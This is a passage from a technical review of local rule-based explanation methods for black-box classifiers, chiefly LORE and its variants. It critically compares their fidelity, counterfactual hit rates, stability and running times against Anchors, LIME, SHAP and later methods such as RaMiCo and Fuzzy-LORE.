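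Guidotti and colleagues combine coverage (c) and precision (p) by taking their harmonic mean, 2cp/(c + p). LORE_sa scored highest, at .694, followed by LORE at .657 and Anchors at .433. However, an empty rule that puts every neighbour in the class of the instance being explained has a coverage of 1 and, in a balanced neighbourhood, a precision of .5. Its harmonic mean is therefore .667, higher than that of LORE or Anchors, even though it explains nothing.

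The coverage figures also raise doubts about whether the neighbourhoods were balanced. If half the neighbours have the same class as the case, a rule with perfect precision can cover at most half of the neighbourhood. In the appendix, LORE_sa's rules for German credit had a precision of 1.00 and a coverage of .87, so about 87% of the neighbours must have had the same class as the case. A rule needs few conditions to cover such a neighbourhood, and these rules averaged fewer than one.

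LORE_sa's rules were about one condition shorter than the anchors. Anchor length varied much more (a standard deviation of 8.2 conditions against 3.9), which suggests that a minority of cases needed very long anchors. The length of LIME's explanations is less informative, because the user sets the number of features. In an example from COMPAS, the anchor combined conditions on many features to reach its precision target. BRL used only the defendant's age, which Guidotti and colleagues considered too simple to be convincing.

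Guidotti and colleagues also ranked six methods on silhouette, fidelity, complexity and instability. LORE_sa had the best average rank, 2.19, followed by Anchors with 3.12, while LIME came last with 3.74. LORE_sa's lead was significant in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test (p < .001), and Friedman tests on each measure rejected the hypothesis that the methods perform equally well (p < 10⁻⁵). In pairwise Nemenyi tests, LORE_sa was significantly better than every other method on fidelity. On each of the other three measures, it did not differ significantly from one other method.

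They add that LORE_sa ranked best on every dataset and for every black box, but MAPLE was ahead on German credit (2.11 against 2.22) and tied with LORE_sa for deep neural networks. The ranking also depends on the choice of measures. It leaves out precision, on which Anchors did better, and running time, on which LIME did better. It includes the silhouette, which gives higher scores to the kind of neighbourhood that LORE_sa's genetic search is designed to produce.

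### The same rule in two neighbourhoods

The significance tests show that the differences in fidelity are unlikely to be due to chance. But Guidotti and colleagues again scored each tree on the neighbours used to fit it, so the tests can't show that fidelity measures the right thing. A tree that keeps splitting until every leaf contains a single class will score 1.00 on those neighbours, however badly it classifies new ones. A fidelity of .99 therefore shows that a small tree can reproduce the labels it was fitted to. It doesn't show how well the tree describes other applicants near the clerk.

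Precision and coverage have a further problem in the 2022 experiments, because each method's rules were scored on that method's own neighbours. Suppose the black box refuses everyone with an income of up to 880, and an explanation contains the rule "income at most 900, deny". Its scores depend on the incomes of the neighbours:

| Neighbours' incomes, evenly spread | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
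| 0 to 2,000 | 45% | 98% |
| 780 to 980 | 60% | 83% |

Both rows use the same rule and black box. The second neighbourhood lies close to the decision boundary, where LORE searches for neighbours, so the rule's small error affects a larger share of the cases. This could explain some of the difference between LORE_sa and Anchors, even if their rules were equally good.

A fairer test would score both rules on the same cases, which neither method had used to build its explanation. It could include both real applicants similar to the clerk and synthetic cases near the boundary, since a rule may do well on one set and badly on the other. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) adapts existing explainers, including Anchors and LORE, to use higher-level concepts instead of individual features, and scores the original and adapted versions in the same neighbourhood. This makes the comparison between two versions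 of one method fairer, but it doesn't show whether LORE's rules are better than anchors.

### Running time

The appendix of the 2022 paper gives running times for explaining an SVM, in seconds per explanation:

| Method | COMPAS | Adult | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| LIME | 1.5 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Anchors | 4.5 | 101.6 | 2.8 |
| LORE_sa | 8.0 | 62.5 | 7.8 |
| BRL | 53.2 | 621.2 | 33.1 |

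LORE_sa was slower than Anchors on two datasets and faster on Adult, where Anchors' running time varied greatly (a standard deviation of 204 seconds). LIME and SHAP were much faster than both.

The main text reports a much longer average time of 316 seconds over all datasets and black boxes, five times the slowest time for LORE_sa in the table. Slower black boxes, such as deep neural networks, may explain some of the gap, but Guidotti and colleagues don't break down the average. The variant that doesn't merge trees took 285 seconds, so merging accounts for only about 30 seconds.

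The difference matters to a bank that has to explain many decisions. Generating 1,000 explanations one after another would take just over two hours at 8 seconds each, and more than three and a half days at 316 seconds each.

*Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) argues that local surrogates are impractical for large numbers of explanations because they need a new model for every case. Its alternative, ILLUME, trains one model on the whole dataset and uses it to explain individual cases. REASONX, by State and colleagues, also avoids a separate search for each rule by reading rules from a fitted tree. They report that it was roughly 10 to 100 times faster than Anchors.

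### A benchmark of four explainers

Bodria et al. compared LIME, SHAP, Anchors and the original LORE in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods*, which first appeared in 2021 and came out in a journal in 2023. The authors include Guidotti, Giannotti and Pedreschi, so this is not an independent test of LORE. They explained logistic regression and two ensembles of trees, XGBoost and CatBoost, on Adult and German credit. They used 50 test records for each fidelity score and 30 for each instability score. The ranges below cover the three black boxes:

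| Method | Fidelity, Adult | Fidelity, German | Instability, Adult | Instability, German | Seconds, Adult | Seconds, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | .96–.98 | .98–1.00 | 0.4–24 | 2.5–26 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.007–0.03 |
| SHAP | .61–.88 | .67–.91 | 0.03–2.2 | 16–38 | 0.001–3 | 0.001–0.002 |
| Anchors | .98–.99 | .62–.80 | 6.5–27 | 101–124 | 2–5 | 2 |
| LORE | .98–.99 | .98 | 22–30 | 622–757 | 15–50 | 2–6 |

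LORE had the most consistent fidelity, but LIME came close in every case and scored higher for two of the three black boxes on German credit. Eight of the 24 fidelity scores were below 90%, five for SHAP and three for Anchors, although Bodria et al. write that fidelity was above 90% for all the methods.

The low scores for SHAP and Anchors are hard to interpret. SHAP does not fit a local surrogate, so Bodria et al. trained a classifier on the sums of its values and measured that classifier's fidelity. For Anchors, they seem to have set the minimum precision to .40 instead of the usual .95. If they also used this setting for the fidelity test, the score of .62 would reflect the setting more than the method.

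In the benchmark, LORE's instability across similar inputs on the German credit dataset was about six times that of Anchors. In the 2022 paper, however, LORE was somewhat more stable than Anchors. The two studies used different black boxes and scales, and the benchmark did not include LORE_sa.

Bodria et al. also give explanations for individual people. For a 35-year-old married man whom XGBoost predicted to earn more than $50,000, the anchor had five conditions, a precision of .96 and a coverage of .01. For a 19-year-old predicted to earn $50,000 or less, it had two conditions, a precision of .97 and a coverage of .37.

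LORE's rule for the 35-year-old included the condition "race > 0.86", which treats a category as a number. A reader can't understand this condition without the key to the codes, even if the rule has high fidelity. The anchors have the same problem, with conditions such as "occupation ≤ 3.00".

His two LORE rules also appear to contradict each other. Under the factual rule, he stays above $50,000 with a capital loss of up to 1,306, but under the counterfactual rule, a loss of 436 or more moves him to the lower class. If only his capital loss changed to 1,000, he would satisfy both rules. Two paths in one tree cannot overlap, so at least one of the printed rules must be wrong or incomplete.

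### Comparisons by other groups

Researchers outside the Pisa group have seldom compared LORE and Anchors directly. The Android malware study in the previous section is an exception, and in it neither method was better on every measure.

Bobek and Nalepa compared their own method, LUX, with three rule-based methods, LORE, Anchors and EXPLAN, on real and synthetic data. They say that, as far as they know, this is the first comprehensive comparison of local rule-based explainers, and they report that LUX did best on simplicity, fidelity, representativeness and consistency. Their comparison is independent of LORE's developers, but they had their own method to promote.

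Practical obstacles may help explain why there are so few comparisons. *DTOR* (2024) introduces a tree-based method for explaining anomalies and compares it with Anchors. It also considers LORE but finds it less user-friendly, because Anchors can be installed with a single command and LORE needs more tuning. The need for tuning conflicts with the 2018 description of LORE as parameter-free. Default settings remove that need only if they work on new data, and in 2018 LORE's developers had tried theirs on only three datasets.

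## Tests with known rules and tests of whether counterfactuals work

The benchmarks against Anchors and LIME measured how well each explanation matched the black box's decisions. They couldn't measure whether an explanation gave the right reasons, because nobody knew the true reasons. Suppose a bank refuses applicants for being young, and in the neighbourhood every young applicant lacks a car and every older one has one. A tree that tests only for a car will match the bank's decisions perfectly but give the wrong reason for all of them.

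Guidotti (2020), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, objected that fidelity only checks the final decision. He proposed instead to test explanation methods on synthetic classifiers built so that the true reason for every decision is known.

### Synthetic black boxes with known reasons

Guidotti and colleagues applied this idea to LORE_sa in 2022. They generated 700 datasets for rule-based black boxes and another 700 for linear ones. Each dataset had 10,000 cases and between 2 and 128 features. At most 31 features carried information about the class, and the rest were random noise. They explained 1,000 cases from each dataset.

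Each rule-based black box was a set of rules extracted from a decision tree trained on the dataset. The correct explanation of a case is the rule that the case satisfies. The linear black boxes were built from randomly generated formulas. For these, the correct explanation is the gradient at the point on the decision boundary closest to the case, which shows how strongly each feature affects the output there.

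To compare such different explanations, Guidotti and colleagues reduced each one to the set of features it includes, as in their stability tests. They then measured how well this set matched the features in the correct answer, using the F1 score, which is calculated the same way as the Dice coefficient in the Android malware study. If the true rule uses age, job and income, and the explanation has age, income and car, the two sets share two features and the score is (2 × 2)/(3 + 3), or .67.

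LORE_sa scored highest on both kinds of black box for datasets with up to 16 features. With more features, it scored about the same as LIME and SHAP on the rule-based black boxes and slightly lower than them on the linear ones. The range where LORE_sa scored highest is realistic, since seven of the ten real tabular datasets in the 2022 experiments have at most 16 features.

Explanation length may account for part of this ranking. LIME's explanations averaged almost ten features in the main experiments. If the true rule has three features and LIME lists ten, including all three, it scores .46. A rule with only two of the three scores .80. Longer explanations have the advantage when the black box is linear and 20 features matter. A rule with four of them then scores .33, and a list with ten of them scores .67.

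The score can also penalise a correct explanation. The 22-year-old man in the loan example had two sufficient reasons for his refusal. If his loan tree were the synthetic black box, the reference answer would be age, sex and income. A rule naming sex, income and the car would score only .67, although it also guarantees the refusal.

Like the developers' stability scores, this score ignores thresholds. This probably made little difference in the experiment, because Guidotti and colleagues describe the informative features as binary. A factual rule must hold for its own case, so if it names a binary feature, the case determines the required value. But using binary features also meant that the test left out one of the harder parts of explaining a loan decision, which is finding the value of a feature such as income at which the black box changes its decision.

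The test also left out counterfactual rules, although the paths of the synthetic trees could have supplied correct ones. Comparing LORE_sa's counterfactual rules with these would have shown how often its own fitted trees fail to identify a smaller change that would alter the prediction.

### How often a counterfactual instance works

Anyone with access to the black box can test a counterfactual rule by editing the case as the rule recommends and submitting the result. Guidotti and colleagues did this in 2018 with the original LORE. They checked whether the black box agreed with the tree about each counterfactual instance. They also measured the tree's fidelity on all the neighbours that its counterfactual rules cover. These are the averages for LORE's genetic search and the four simpler neighbourhoods from the same experiment:

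| Neighbourhood | Counterfactual hit rate | Fidelity under the counterfactual rules |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | .588 | .756 |
| 100 nearest real cases | .349 | .583 |
| Nearest cases plus random ones | .494 | .712 |
| The same, thinned out | .501 | .708 |
| The same, balanced by oversampling | .491 | .733 |

LORE had the best hit rate, but about four in ten of its counterfactual instances failed, even though the same trees had a fidelity of .993 on the whole neighbourhood.

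Both figures can be correct because a counterfactual instance lies just past the tree's threshold. Suppose the clerk's neighbours have incomes spread evenly between 700 and 1,100, and the black box grants a loan above 903. A tree that puts the threshold at 900 is wrong only about neighbours with incomes between 900 and 903, who make up less than 1% of the total, so its fidelity is about .993. But the clerk's counterfactual instance has an income of 901, so the black box refuses it.

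If the tree had put the threshold at 906 instead, its fidelity would be the same and the counterfactual instance would work. A tree whose thresholds are too low as often as too high would therefore have a hit rate of about one half on numerical features, however small its errors, so .588 isn't surprising. Setting the counterfactual income further past the threshold, say at 950, would avoid many of these failures, but the clerk would then have to earn more than the black box requires.

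However, thresholds can't explain all the failures. Fidelity under the counterfactual rules covers neighbours throughout the region, including those far from the threshold, and it was still only .756, compared with .959 for the factual rules. LORE's trees clearly described the decision the applicant received more accurately than the one the applicant wanted.

LORE's scores had a standard deviation of .40, close to the maximum of .43 for scores between 0 and 1 with an average of .756. The standard deviation reaches that maximum only if every case scores exactly 0 or 1, so most cases must have had counterfactual rules that were almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong, with perhaps a quarter in the second group. An applicant can't tell from the explanation which kind of rule it contains.

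The hit rates also provide better evidence for the genetic search than overall fidelity did. Oversampling the rarer class had achieved most of the same gain in fidelity, but it did not improve the hit rate, which was .491 with oversampling and .494 without. Oversampling copies existing cases, so it adds no new points near the boundary. The genetic search produces many, which is probably why its counterfactual instances worked more often.

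### Cases left without a counterfactual instance

LORE_sa discards the counterfactual instances that fail, so some applicants may receive none. Guidotti and colleagues do not report how many instances it discarded or how many cases it left without one.

The 2018 hit rate allows a rough calculation. If each instance works with a probability of .588, independently of the others, the chance that all of them fail depends on how many rules the case has:

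| Counterfactual rules for the case | Chance that no instance works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 7% |

Across the four kinds of black box, LORE_sa produced an average of 2.4 to 3.0 counterfactual rules per case without constraints, but only 1.2 to 1.9 with them. Applicants who state what they can't change would therefore be left without a working rule most often. It is also optimistic to assume that rules fail independently, because rules from one badly fitted tree are likely to fail together. The hit rate comes from the single-tree LORE, though, and merging five trees may have improved it.

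The missing share also affects the average distance and plausibility of counterfactual instances. If a method drops its failures before these are measured, the averages describe only the cases where it succeeded. A fair comparison would also include the share of cases with at least one valid instance. State and colleagues report a similar figure for REASONX, the share of cases for which it found a counterfactual rule.

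### RaMiCo

A later paper, *Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification* (Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, 2025), introduced a method called RaMiCo and used the same kind of test to compare it with LORE and other methods. Guidotti, who helped develop LORE, is one of the paper's four authors.

RaMiCo doesn't fit a tree. It collects changes that reverse the black box's decision and summarises them:

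1. Choose some real records from one class and, for each of them, several records from other classes. RaMiCo picks some pairs near the decision boundary, some that are typical of their classes, and some at random.
2. Copy one feature value at a time from the second record of a pair into the first, and query the black box after each change.
3. Save every change that moves the record to another class.
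4. Average the saved changes that involve the same feature and the same two classes.

If raising the age from 30 to 35, from 32 to 38 and from 28 to 33 each moved a record from class 0 to class 1, the rule would be to raise the age from 30 to about 35.3. These rules describe the whole model. To explain the model's decision about one person, RaMiCo looks up the saved changes for the most similar records, averages them for each feature, and applies all the averaged changes together.

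Gagliardi and colleagues define fidelity as the share of cases that the black box moves to the predicted class once they have made the changes in the explanation. This is closer to the counterfactual hit rate than to fidelity as defined elsewhere in the LORE literature. They tested a neural network and XGBoost on Adult, a customer dataset from a telephone company (Telco), a car-rating dataset, and two datasets from a manufacturer of machines for tissue paper (Res and Bulk). Their baseline was a single surrogate tree for the whole dataset. These are the success rates, averaged over the two models:

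| Dataset | RaMiCo | Surrogate tree | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 74.7% | 56.7% | 63.2% |
| Bulk | 77.0% | 73.7% | 60.1% |
| Car Evaluation | 80.9% | 91.8% | 68.4% |
| Res | 88.4% | 85.8% | 74.8% |
| Telco | 47.4% | 42.7% | 40.3% |

RaMiCo averaged 73.7% overall, the surrogate tree 70.15% and LORE 61.3%. RaMiCo scored higher than LORE for every combination of dataset and model, although the difference for XGBoost on Telco was not statistically significant. LORE beat the surrogate tree only on Adult and, narrowly, for XGBoost on Telco. On Telco, all three methods failed more often than they succeeded.

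Gagliardi and colleagues describe a version of LORE that builds several trees and merges them, so it appears to be LORE_sa. They must have applied its counterfactual rules directly, because LORE_sa's own check would have removed the failures. If so, 61.3% is the best available estimate of how often LORE_sa's counterfactual rules work before that check. This is close to the 2018 figure of 58.8%, which suggests that merging the trees did little to improve the counterfactual rules, although the datasets and models were different.

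The test favours the other two methods in some ways. RaMiCo takes its new values from real records in another class, which may lie well beyond the boundary. The surrogate-tree baseline raises a feature by a full standard deviation. If the researchers edited the cases for LORE in its usual way, they stopped just past the threshold, where small errors matter most. In that case, the comparison is a fair test of each method's advice, but it doesn't show that LORE's rules describe the black box less accurately over the whole region. Measuring how far each method moved the cases would have helped to separate the quality of the advice from the accuracy of the rules.

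The researchers also measured fidelity on the training data, which is where RaMiCo finds its pairs. This matters little on Adult, which has over 30,000 records, but Res has only 382, so RaMiCo may have already saved changes for some of the cases it had to explain. LORE doesn't use the training data. RaMiCo's user can also raise its success rate by applying more of the saved changes at once, but this makes the explanations longer. Even so, RaMiCo's rules were shorter than LORE's on average.

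RaMiCo saves a change only if that change is enough by itself, so it can't detect when a decision depends on two changes together. For example, if a young man needs to be both over 25 and a car owner to get a loan, RaMiCo would never record that combination. LORE's tree can contain such a path, although LORE won't report it if another path needs fewer changes.

Gagliardi and colleagues also tested counterfactual rules against a known answer, which the LORE_sa paper does not do. They used an ordinary decision tree as the classifier and counted how many of its leaves had a matching RaMiCo rule. At the largest setting, RaMiCo recovered 94% of the leaves on Res and 90% on Bulk, but only 46% on Telco and 39% on Adult. The test did not include LORE, so LORE still has no comparable figure.

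### Comparison with dedicated counterfactual methods

In 2022, Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE_sa with two methods that search directly for a counterfactual instance and don't produce rules. One, which they call SOC, finds instances by numerical optimisation. The other, a brute-force search, tries combinations of new feature values and keeps those that change the decision.

They measured how far each counterfactual instance was from the original case, and used two measures of plausibility. One is the distance to the nearest real record other than the case itself. The other comes from an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random and treats records that are easy to separate from the rest as outliers. Lower values are better in every column:

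| Method | Distance from the case | Distance to nearest real record | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | .170 | .166 | 1.074 |
| Brute force | .056 | .067 | 1.221 |
| LORE_sa | .093 | .026 | 1.007 |
| Variant with pooled neighbourhoods | .111 | .019 | 1.060 |

Brute force found the closest instances, while the two versions of LORE found the most plausible ones. For the 20-year-old defendant whom a neural network rated as high risk, SOC returned an implausible instance with an age of 17.31 and 4.34 prior arrests. He can't become younger, and the number of arrests has to be a whole number.

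LORE_sa also needed fewer changes than SOC, averaging 1.1 to 1.5 features across four datasets compared with SOC's 1.6 to 5.8. With constraints, LORE_sa's averages rose to 1.3 to 2.3, still below SOC's on each dataset. SOC offered more alternatives, with 3.5 to 9.6 instances per case compared with 1.4 to 3.5 rules for LORE_sa without constraints. SOC was also faster, taking 39 seconds per explanation for an SVM on Adult, compared with 62 for LORE_sa.

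The numbers of changes aren't quite comparable, because Guidotti and colleagues counted them differently for each method. For SOC, they counted the features that differ in a finished instance. For LORE_sa, they counted the violated conditions in its rules, which LORE_sa keeps even when the corresponding instance fails. A rule with only one violated condition therefore improves LORE_sa's average even if making that change doesn't work. Counting only the changes in valid instances would have removed this advantage.

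Brute force may be the stronger competitor when someone only wants to know what to change. Suppose it tries ten alternative values per feature and changes at most two features at a time. For the clerk's four features, it needs 40 queries for single changes and 600 for pairs. With 20 features, it needs 19,200 in total, still far below LORE_sa's maximum of 100,000. Every instance it keeps is valid, and LORE_sa's rules seldom require more than two changes. However, brute force can miss a threshold between the values it tries, and it gives the clerk a list of examples with no rule to connect them, whereas LORE_sa uses its extra queries to produce one.

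### A benchmark of counterfactual methods

*Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, Guidotti's 2022 survey, compares a larger group of counterfactual methods on Adult, COMPAS, FICO and German credit. The black boxes were random forests and deep neural networks, and each method had to explain 100 test cases for each combination of dataset and black box. The survey describes LORE but doesn't include it in the experiments.

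Many of the methods in the survey often returned nothing, including several of the existing software packages that can return more than one counterfactual instance. Only three of those packages found at least 80% of the number requested. For a refused applicant in the German credit data, three of the methods found no counterfactual instance, even after Guidotti tried different settings. LORE_sa would therefore not be unusual if it sometimes found no valid instance, but without a figure for how often this happens, we can't tell whether it does better or worse than these methods.

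The method most similar to LORE in the experiments was a simple tree-based one. It fits a surrogate tree to a reference dataset and, like LORE, ranks the paths to another class by how many of their conditions the case violates. It then picks the record in the leaf that is closest to the case, overwrites any features that the person can't change, and checks the result with the black box.

For the refused German credit applicant, this method gave three counterfactual instances. All of them removed the applicant's telephone, and each also made two or four other changes, such as a different job or different savings. But three other methods, including brute force, found that removing the telephone was enough by itself. The tree-based method made unnecessary changes because it copied them from real records along with the one that mattered. LORE would avoid many of these, since it edits only the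 features that violate a rule's conditions. (An auditor might also ask why the model prefers people without a telephone.)

Overall, Guidotti found that methods that take their values from real records best balanced similarity, diversity and plausibility. Methods that don't rely on numerical optimisation were faster and better at guaranteeing valid and actionable results, while random procedures tended to make methods less stable. LORE_sa avoids numerical optimisation but generates its neighbours at random. Guidotti also cautions that measuring plausibility by the distance to the nearest real record may not detect impossible combinations of values. The same caution applies to LORE_sa's good score on a similar measure.

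The survey mentions selecting counterfactual examples from the neighbours in the leaves of LORE's tree as a simple way to reduce the number of cases without a valid instance. The black box has already labelled these neighbours. In the original LORE, a leaf for "grant" contains mostly neighbours that the black box approved, so the clerk could receive the closest approved one without further queries. That neighbour might differ from the clerk in more features than necessary, or in features that can't change. Undoing the changes one at a time, as suggested earlier for superfluous changes, could remove many of these differences. The clerk would then get an instance that works even when the tree has put the threshold in slightly the wrong place.

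## Other local trees for tabular data

Other methods also generate neighbours, fit a tree to them and extract rules from the tree, but they do one or more of these steps differently from LORE. Several of these changes address LORE's main weaknesses: its neighbourhoods vary from run to run, and its counterfactual rules often fail.

### A guided search for neighbours

Najlaa Maaroof, Antonio Moreno and colleagues, of the Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona, replaced LORE's genetic algorithm with a systematic search. Their method, Guided-LORE, starts from the case, changes one feature at a time by a fixed step, up or down, and queries the black box about each new version. If the decision stays the same, the version becomes a starting point for further changes, and the search always continues from the version closest to the case. If the decision changes, the search has reached the boundary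 and stops in that direction. For the other half of the neighbourhood, Guided-LORE takes the closest real record with a different decision and searches around it in the same way.

This search uses no random numbers, so it should remove the main reason LORE's explanations differ between runs, but the group's published tests don't measure stability.

*Contextualized LORE for Fuzzy Attributes* (Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues, 2021) introduced a variant of LORE called C-LORE-F. The user marks each feature as fixed, only rising, only falling or free, and the search makes only the permitted changes. If age can only rise, the half of the neighbourhood generated around a 22-year-old applicant contains nobody younger than 22.

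With the procedure as described, a fixed feature such as sex never varies within either half of the neighbourhood. If the case is a refused man and the closest approved record is a woman, all the refused neighbours will be men and all the approved ones women. A tree can then separate the two halves perfectly by sex. If the black box ignores sex, the tree would still have perfect fidelity on the neighbourhood, but its counterfactual rule would be worthless.

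Maaroof and colleagues compared the three methods on Adult, German credit and a medical dataset. The black boxes were a fuzzy random forest and a single fuzzy decision tree:

| Black box | Method | Fidelity | Fidelity under the factual rule | Counterfactual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy forest | LORE | .98 | .97 | .43 |
| | Guided-LORE | .99 | .99 | .47 |
| | C-LORE-F | .99 | .99 | .58 |
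| Fuzzy tree | LORE | .98 | .98 | .45 |
| | Guided-LORE | .98 | .85 | .50 |
| | C-LORE-F | .99 | .97 | .41 |

The guided search improved the hit rate by only four or five percentage points over LORE. C-LORE-F did best for the forest but worst for the single tree, although Maaroof and colleagues describe it as very close to the best method there. Even with its hit rate of .58, about four in ten counterfactual instances failed, so a more orderly neighbourhood didn't solve LORE's main problem with counterfactuals.

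Bobek and Nalepa's LUX relies even less on synthetic data. It looks for dense clusters of real cases that matter most to the decision boundary, and it can use feature-importance scores, such as SHAP values, to guide how it builds the tree. The tree can also use oblique splits, which test a weighted sum of features. One such split can compare annual income with the loan amount exactly, but the resulting rule is harder to read.

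### Categories that overlap

An ordinary tree with a split at 9 sends blood values of 8.9 and 9.1 down different branches. In a fuzzy tree, a value can belong partly to several categories. In *Fuzzy-LORE*, Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues (2022) fitted a fuzzy tree to neighbours generated as in C-LORE-F. They tested the method on a classifier that a hospital in Reus, Spain, uses to assess diabetic patients' risk of retinopathy, a disease of the retina.

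One patient had an HbA1c level (a measure of long-term blood sugar) of 9. This belonged to the category "8 to 9" with a degree of 0.2 and to "more than 9" with a degree of 0.8. The tree's rule was that an HbA1c level of more than 9 means high risk. Fuzzy-LORE calculates a rule's confidence by multiplying the lowest degree to which the patient meets any of its conditions by the rule's support in the neighbourhood. Here the confidence was 0.757, which implies a support of about 0.95. The tree gives each class the highest confidence among that class's rules, then predicts the class with the higher confidence.

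A counterfactual rule for the same patient required an HbA1c level of "6 to 7" and a normal result on a kidney test. The kidney result was already normal, but the patient's HbA1c level had zero membership in "6 to 7", so the rule had a confidence of 0. Fuzzy-LORE recalculated the confidence as if the patient fully met the HbA1c condition and got .78. This was higher than the original rule's .757, so Fuzzy-LORE kept the counterfactual rule. It then set the HbA1c level to 6.5, the middle of the range where membership in "6 to 7" is highest.

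Moving to the middle of a category should avoid many of the failures that occur when LORE moves a value just past the tree's threshold, and the results are consistent with this. On 1,111 test patients, the counterfactual hit rate was .79 for LORE, .83 for Guided-LORE, .89 for C-LORE-F and .96 for Fuzzy-LORE. But the patient may receive a more demanding target than the classifier requires. A level of 7.5 might have been enough, and a few more queries would have shown whether it was.

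The developers ran this comparison themselves, on one private dataset with only nine features. All the methods did unusually well on it, including LORE, which had averaged a hit rate of .43 for the fuzzy forest across the earlier paper's three datasets. A domain expert had also defined the medical categories, whereas an algorithm had produced those for Adult and German credit. Fuzzy-LORE's advantage may therefore be smaller where nobody has defined good categories.

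A patient can partly satisfy several rules at once, so Fuzzy-LORE gives up to three rules with the highest confidence as reasons for a decision, while LORE gives only the path that the case follows. Unlike an ordinary path, these rules don't logically guarantee the same decision for every patient who satisfies them, because a rule for the other class may have a higher confidence for another patient.

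### One tree for several classes

A classifier of defendants might return probabilities for low, medium and high risk. LIME explains each class with a separate linear model, and the three explanations can be hard to reconcile, especially if they use different features. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) fits one regression tree to all three probabilities. Each leaf holds a full set, such as 10% low, 60% medium and 30% high, so the same split conditions explain all three. A defendant can also use the tree to see what would move the prediction from high risk to medium or to low.

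Sokol and Flach claim strong fidelity guarantees, which are possible partly because LIME-style methods describe altered cases with yes-or-no components. Ten components allow only 1,024 versions, and a tree with enough leaves can treat each one separately, but a tree that large would no longer be easy to read. For tabular data, a component may record only whether income stays within a range, so the tree can't place a threshold inside that range. Sokol and Flach compared their method with LIME on images and tables, and a journal version, *LIMETREE*, followed five years later, in 2025.

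Multi-label classifiers can give one case several labels at once. If a classifier can predict any combination of ten diagnoses, it has 1,024 possible outputs, and "a different decision" could mean adding one diagnosis or replacing them all. MARLENA, by Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues from the Pisa group, generates neighbours suited to such decisions and fits a multi-label tree, whose rule explains the whole set of labels. LORE_sa also has a multi-label extension. With either method, a counterfactual is useful to a patient only if it specifies which diagnosis would change.

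### Softer splits

In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) convert an ordinary local tree into a small neural network. The first layer has one unit per split, which outputs +1 or −1 depending on which side of the split the case falls. The second layer has one unit per leaf, and only the unit for the case's leaf outputs +1. The output layer returns that leaf's value. At this stage, the network makes the same predictions as the tree.

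They then replace each hard threshold with a smooth curve, tanh(γu), where *u* is the distance from the threshold and γ controls how sharp the change is. This allows them to adjust all the splits and leaf values together, using the black box's outputs on LIME's weighted neighbours. They tested the method on a neural network with four hidden layers, using eight datasets. Fidelity here is R², and stability is the average cosine similarity between feature weights from repeated runs on the same case:

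| Dataset | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, tree | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, tree | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | .527 | .686 | .785 | .986 | .991 |
| Iris | .554 | .777 | .860 | .997 | .943 |
| Wine | .321 | .395 | .518 | .997 | .998 |
| Digits | .243 | .440 | .577 | .961 | .816 |
| Covertype | .362 | .556 | .632 | .983 | .931 |
| California Housing | .297 | .890 | .960 | .999 | .973 |
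| Diabetes | .886 | .562 | .920 | .999 | .998 |
| Ames Housing | .865 | .506 | .713 | .996 | .990 |

The neural tree fitted better than the ordinary tree on every dataset and better than the linear model on all but Ames Housing. GLIME, a variant of LIME with different sampling, uses a linear surrogate but fitted better than the neural tree on Breast Cancer (.825) and Ames Housing (.913), so better neighbours can help more than a more flexible surrogate.

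Stability fell on six of the eight datasets, with the largest drop on Digits. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that more variation between runs can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. This is little help to an applicant who sees only one run and can't tell whether its explanation is faithful.

They also argue that a user can still read a path from root to leaf as a rule. But their experiments set γ to 1, which makes the splits very soft. If income runs from 0 to 1 and an applicant is 0.1 above the threshold, the hard split gives 1 and the soft one gives about 0.10. Several leaves then contribute to the prediction, so a single path no longer determines it. The tests therefore compare lists of feature weights rather than rules, and they include neither LORE nor Anchors.

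### Choosing the class to compare with

A LORE counterfactual may lead to any class other than the current one. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) lets the user choose the alternative class, called the foil. For example, a defendant with a high risk score could ask why the score was not low.

Their method labels neighbours according to whether the black box puts them in the foil class, and gives more weight to neighbours close to the case. It fits a tree to these two groups and finds the leaf where the case falls. It then selects the foil leaf with the fewest decision nodes between it and the case's leaf. It removes the nodes that the paths to both leaves share and reports the remaining conditions on the path to the foil leaf.

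The foil method measures closeness in the tree, while LORE counts violated conditions. Suppose the 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 already has a car. In the clerk's loan tree, there are three paths to a grant on which the clerk fails only one condition: an income above 900, a job as an employer, or an age over 25. LORE returns all three. The foil method returns only the first, because its leaf is next to the clerk's. Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that the nearest leaf may cover few cases or be inaccurate, and suggest a search that favours more accurate leaves.

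They tested the method on three small datasets with four kinds of classifier. The explanations had 1.33 conditions on average, and the trees had an average fidelity (F1) of .93 on held-out real cases. The diabetes results need caution. All four classifiers had a perfect F1 score, and the paper counts nine features, while the public dataset has eight measurements plus the diagnosis. If the diagnosis was among the inputs, a single condition could explain every prediction, which would fit the average length of .98 for three of the classifiers. (An average below 1 also means that at least 2% of the cases got no explanation.)

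The printed example also seems to be reversed. According to the example, an iris would be Versicolor instead of Setosa if its petals were at most 0.8 cm wide, but in the Iris data all Setosa petals are narrower than that and all Versicolor petals are wider. The study did not compare the method with LORE or Anchors. In all its tests, the foil was the second most likely class.

### Trees as linear constraints

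REASONX leaves the generation of neighbours to its user and concentrates on what one can ask of a finished tree. State and colleagues treat each path as a set of linear inequalities. The user can add further inequalities, including ones that link the original case to the counterfactual one or link several features to each other. A query then takes these steps:

1. Combine the path that the case follows with each path to the requested class and with the user's constraints.
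2. Discard every combination that no case could satisfy.
3. For each remaining path, return the region of counterfactual cases or, on request, the closest case in it.

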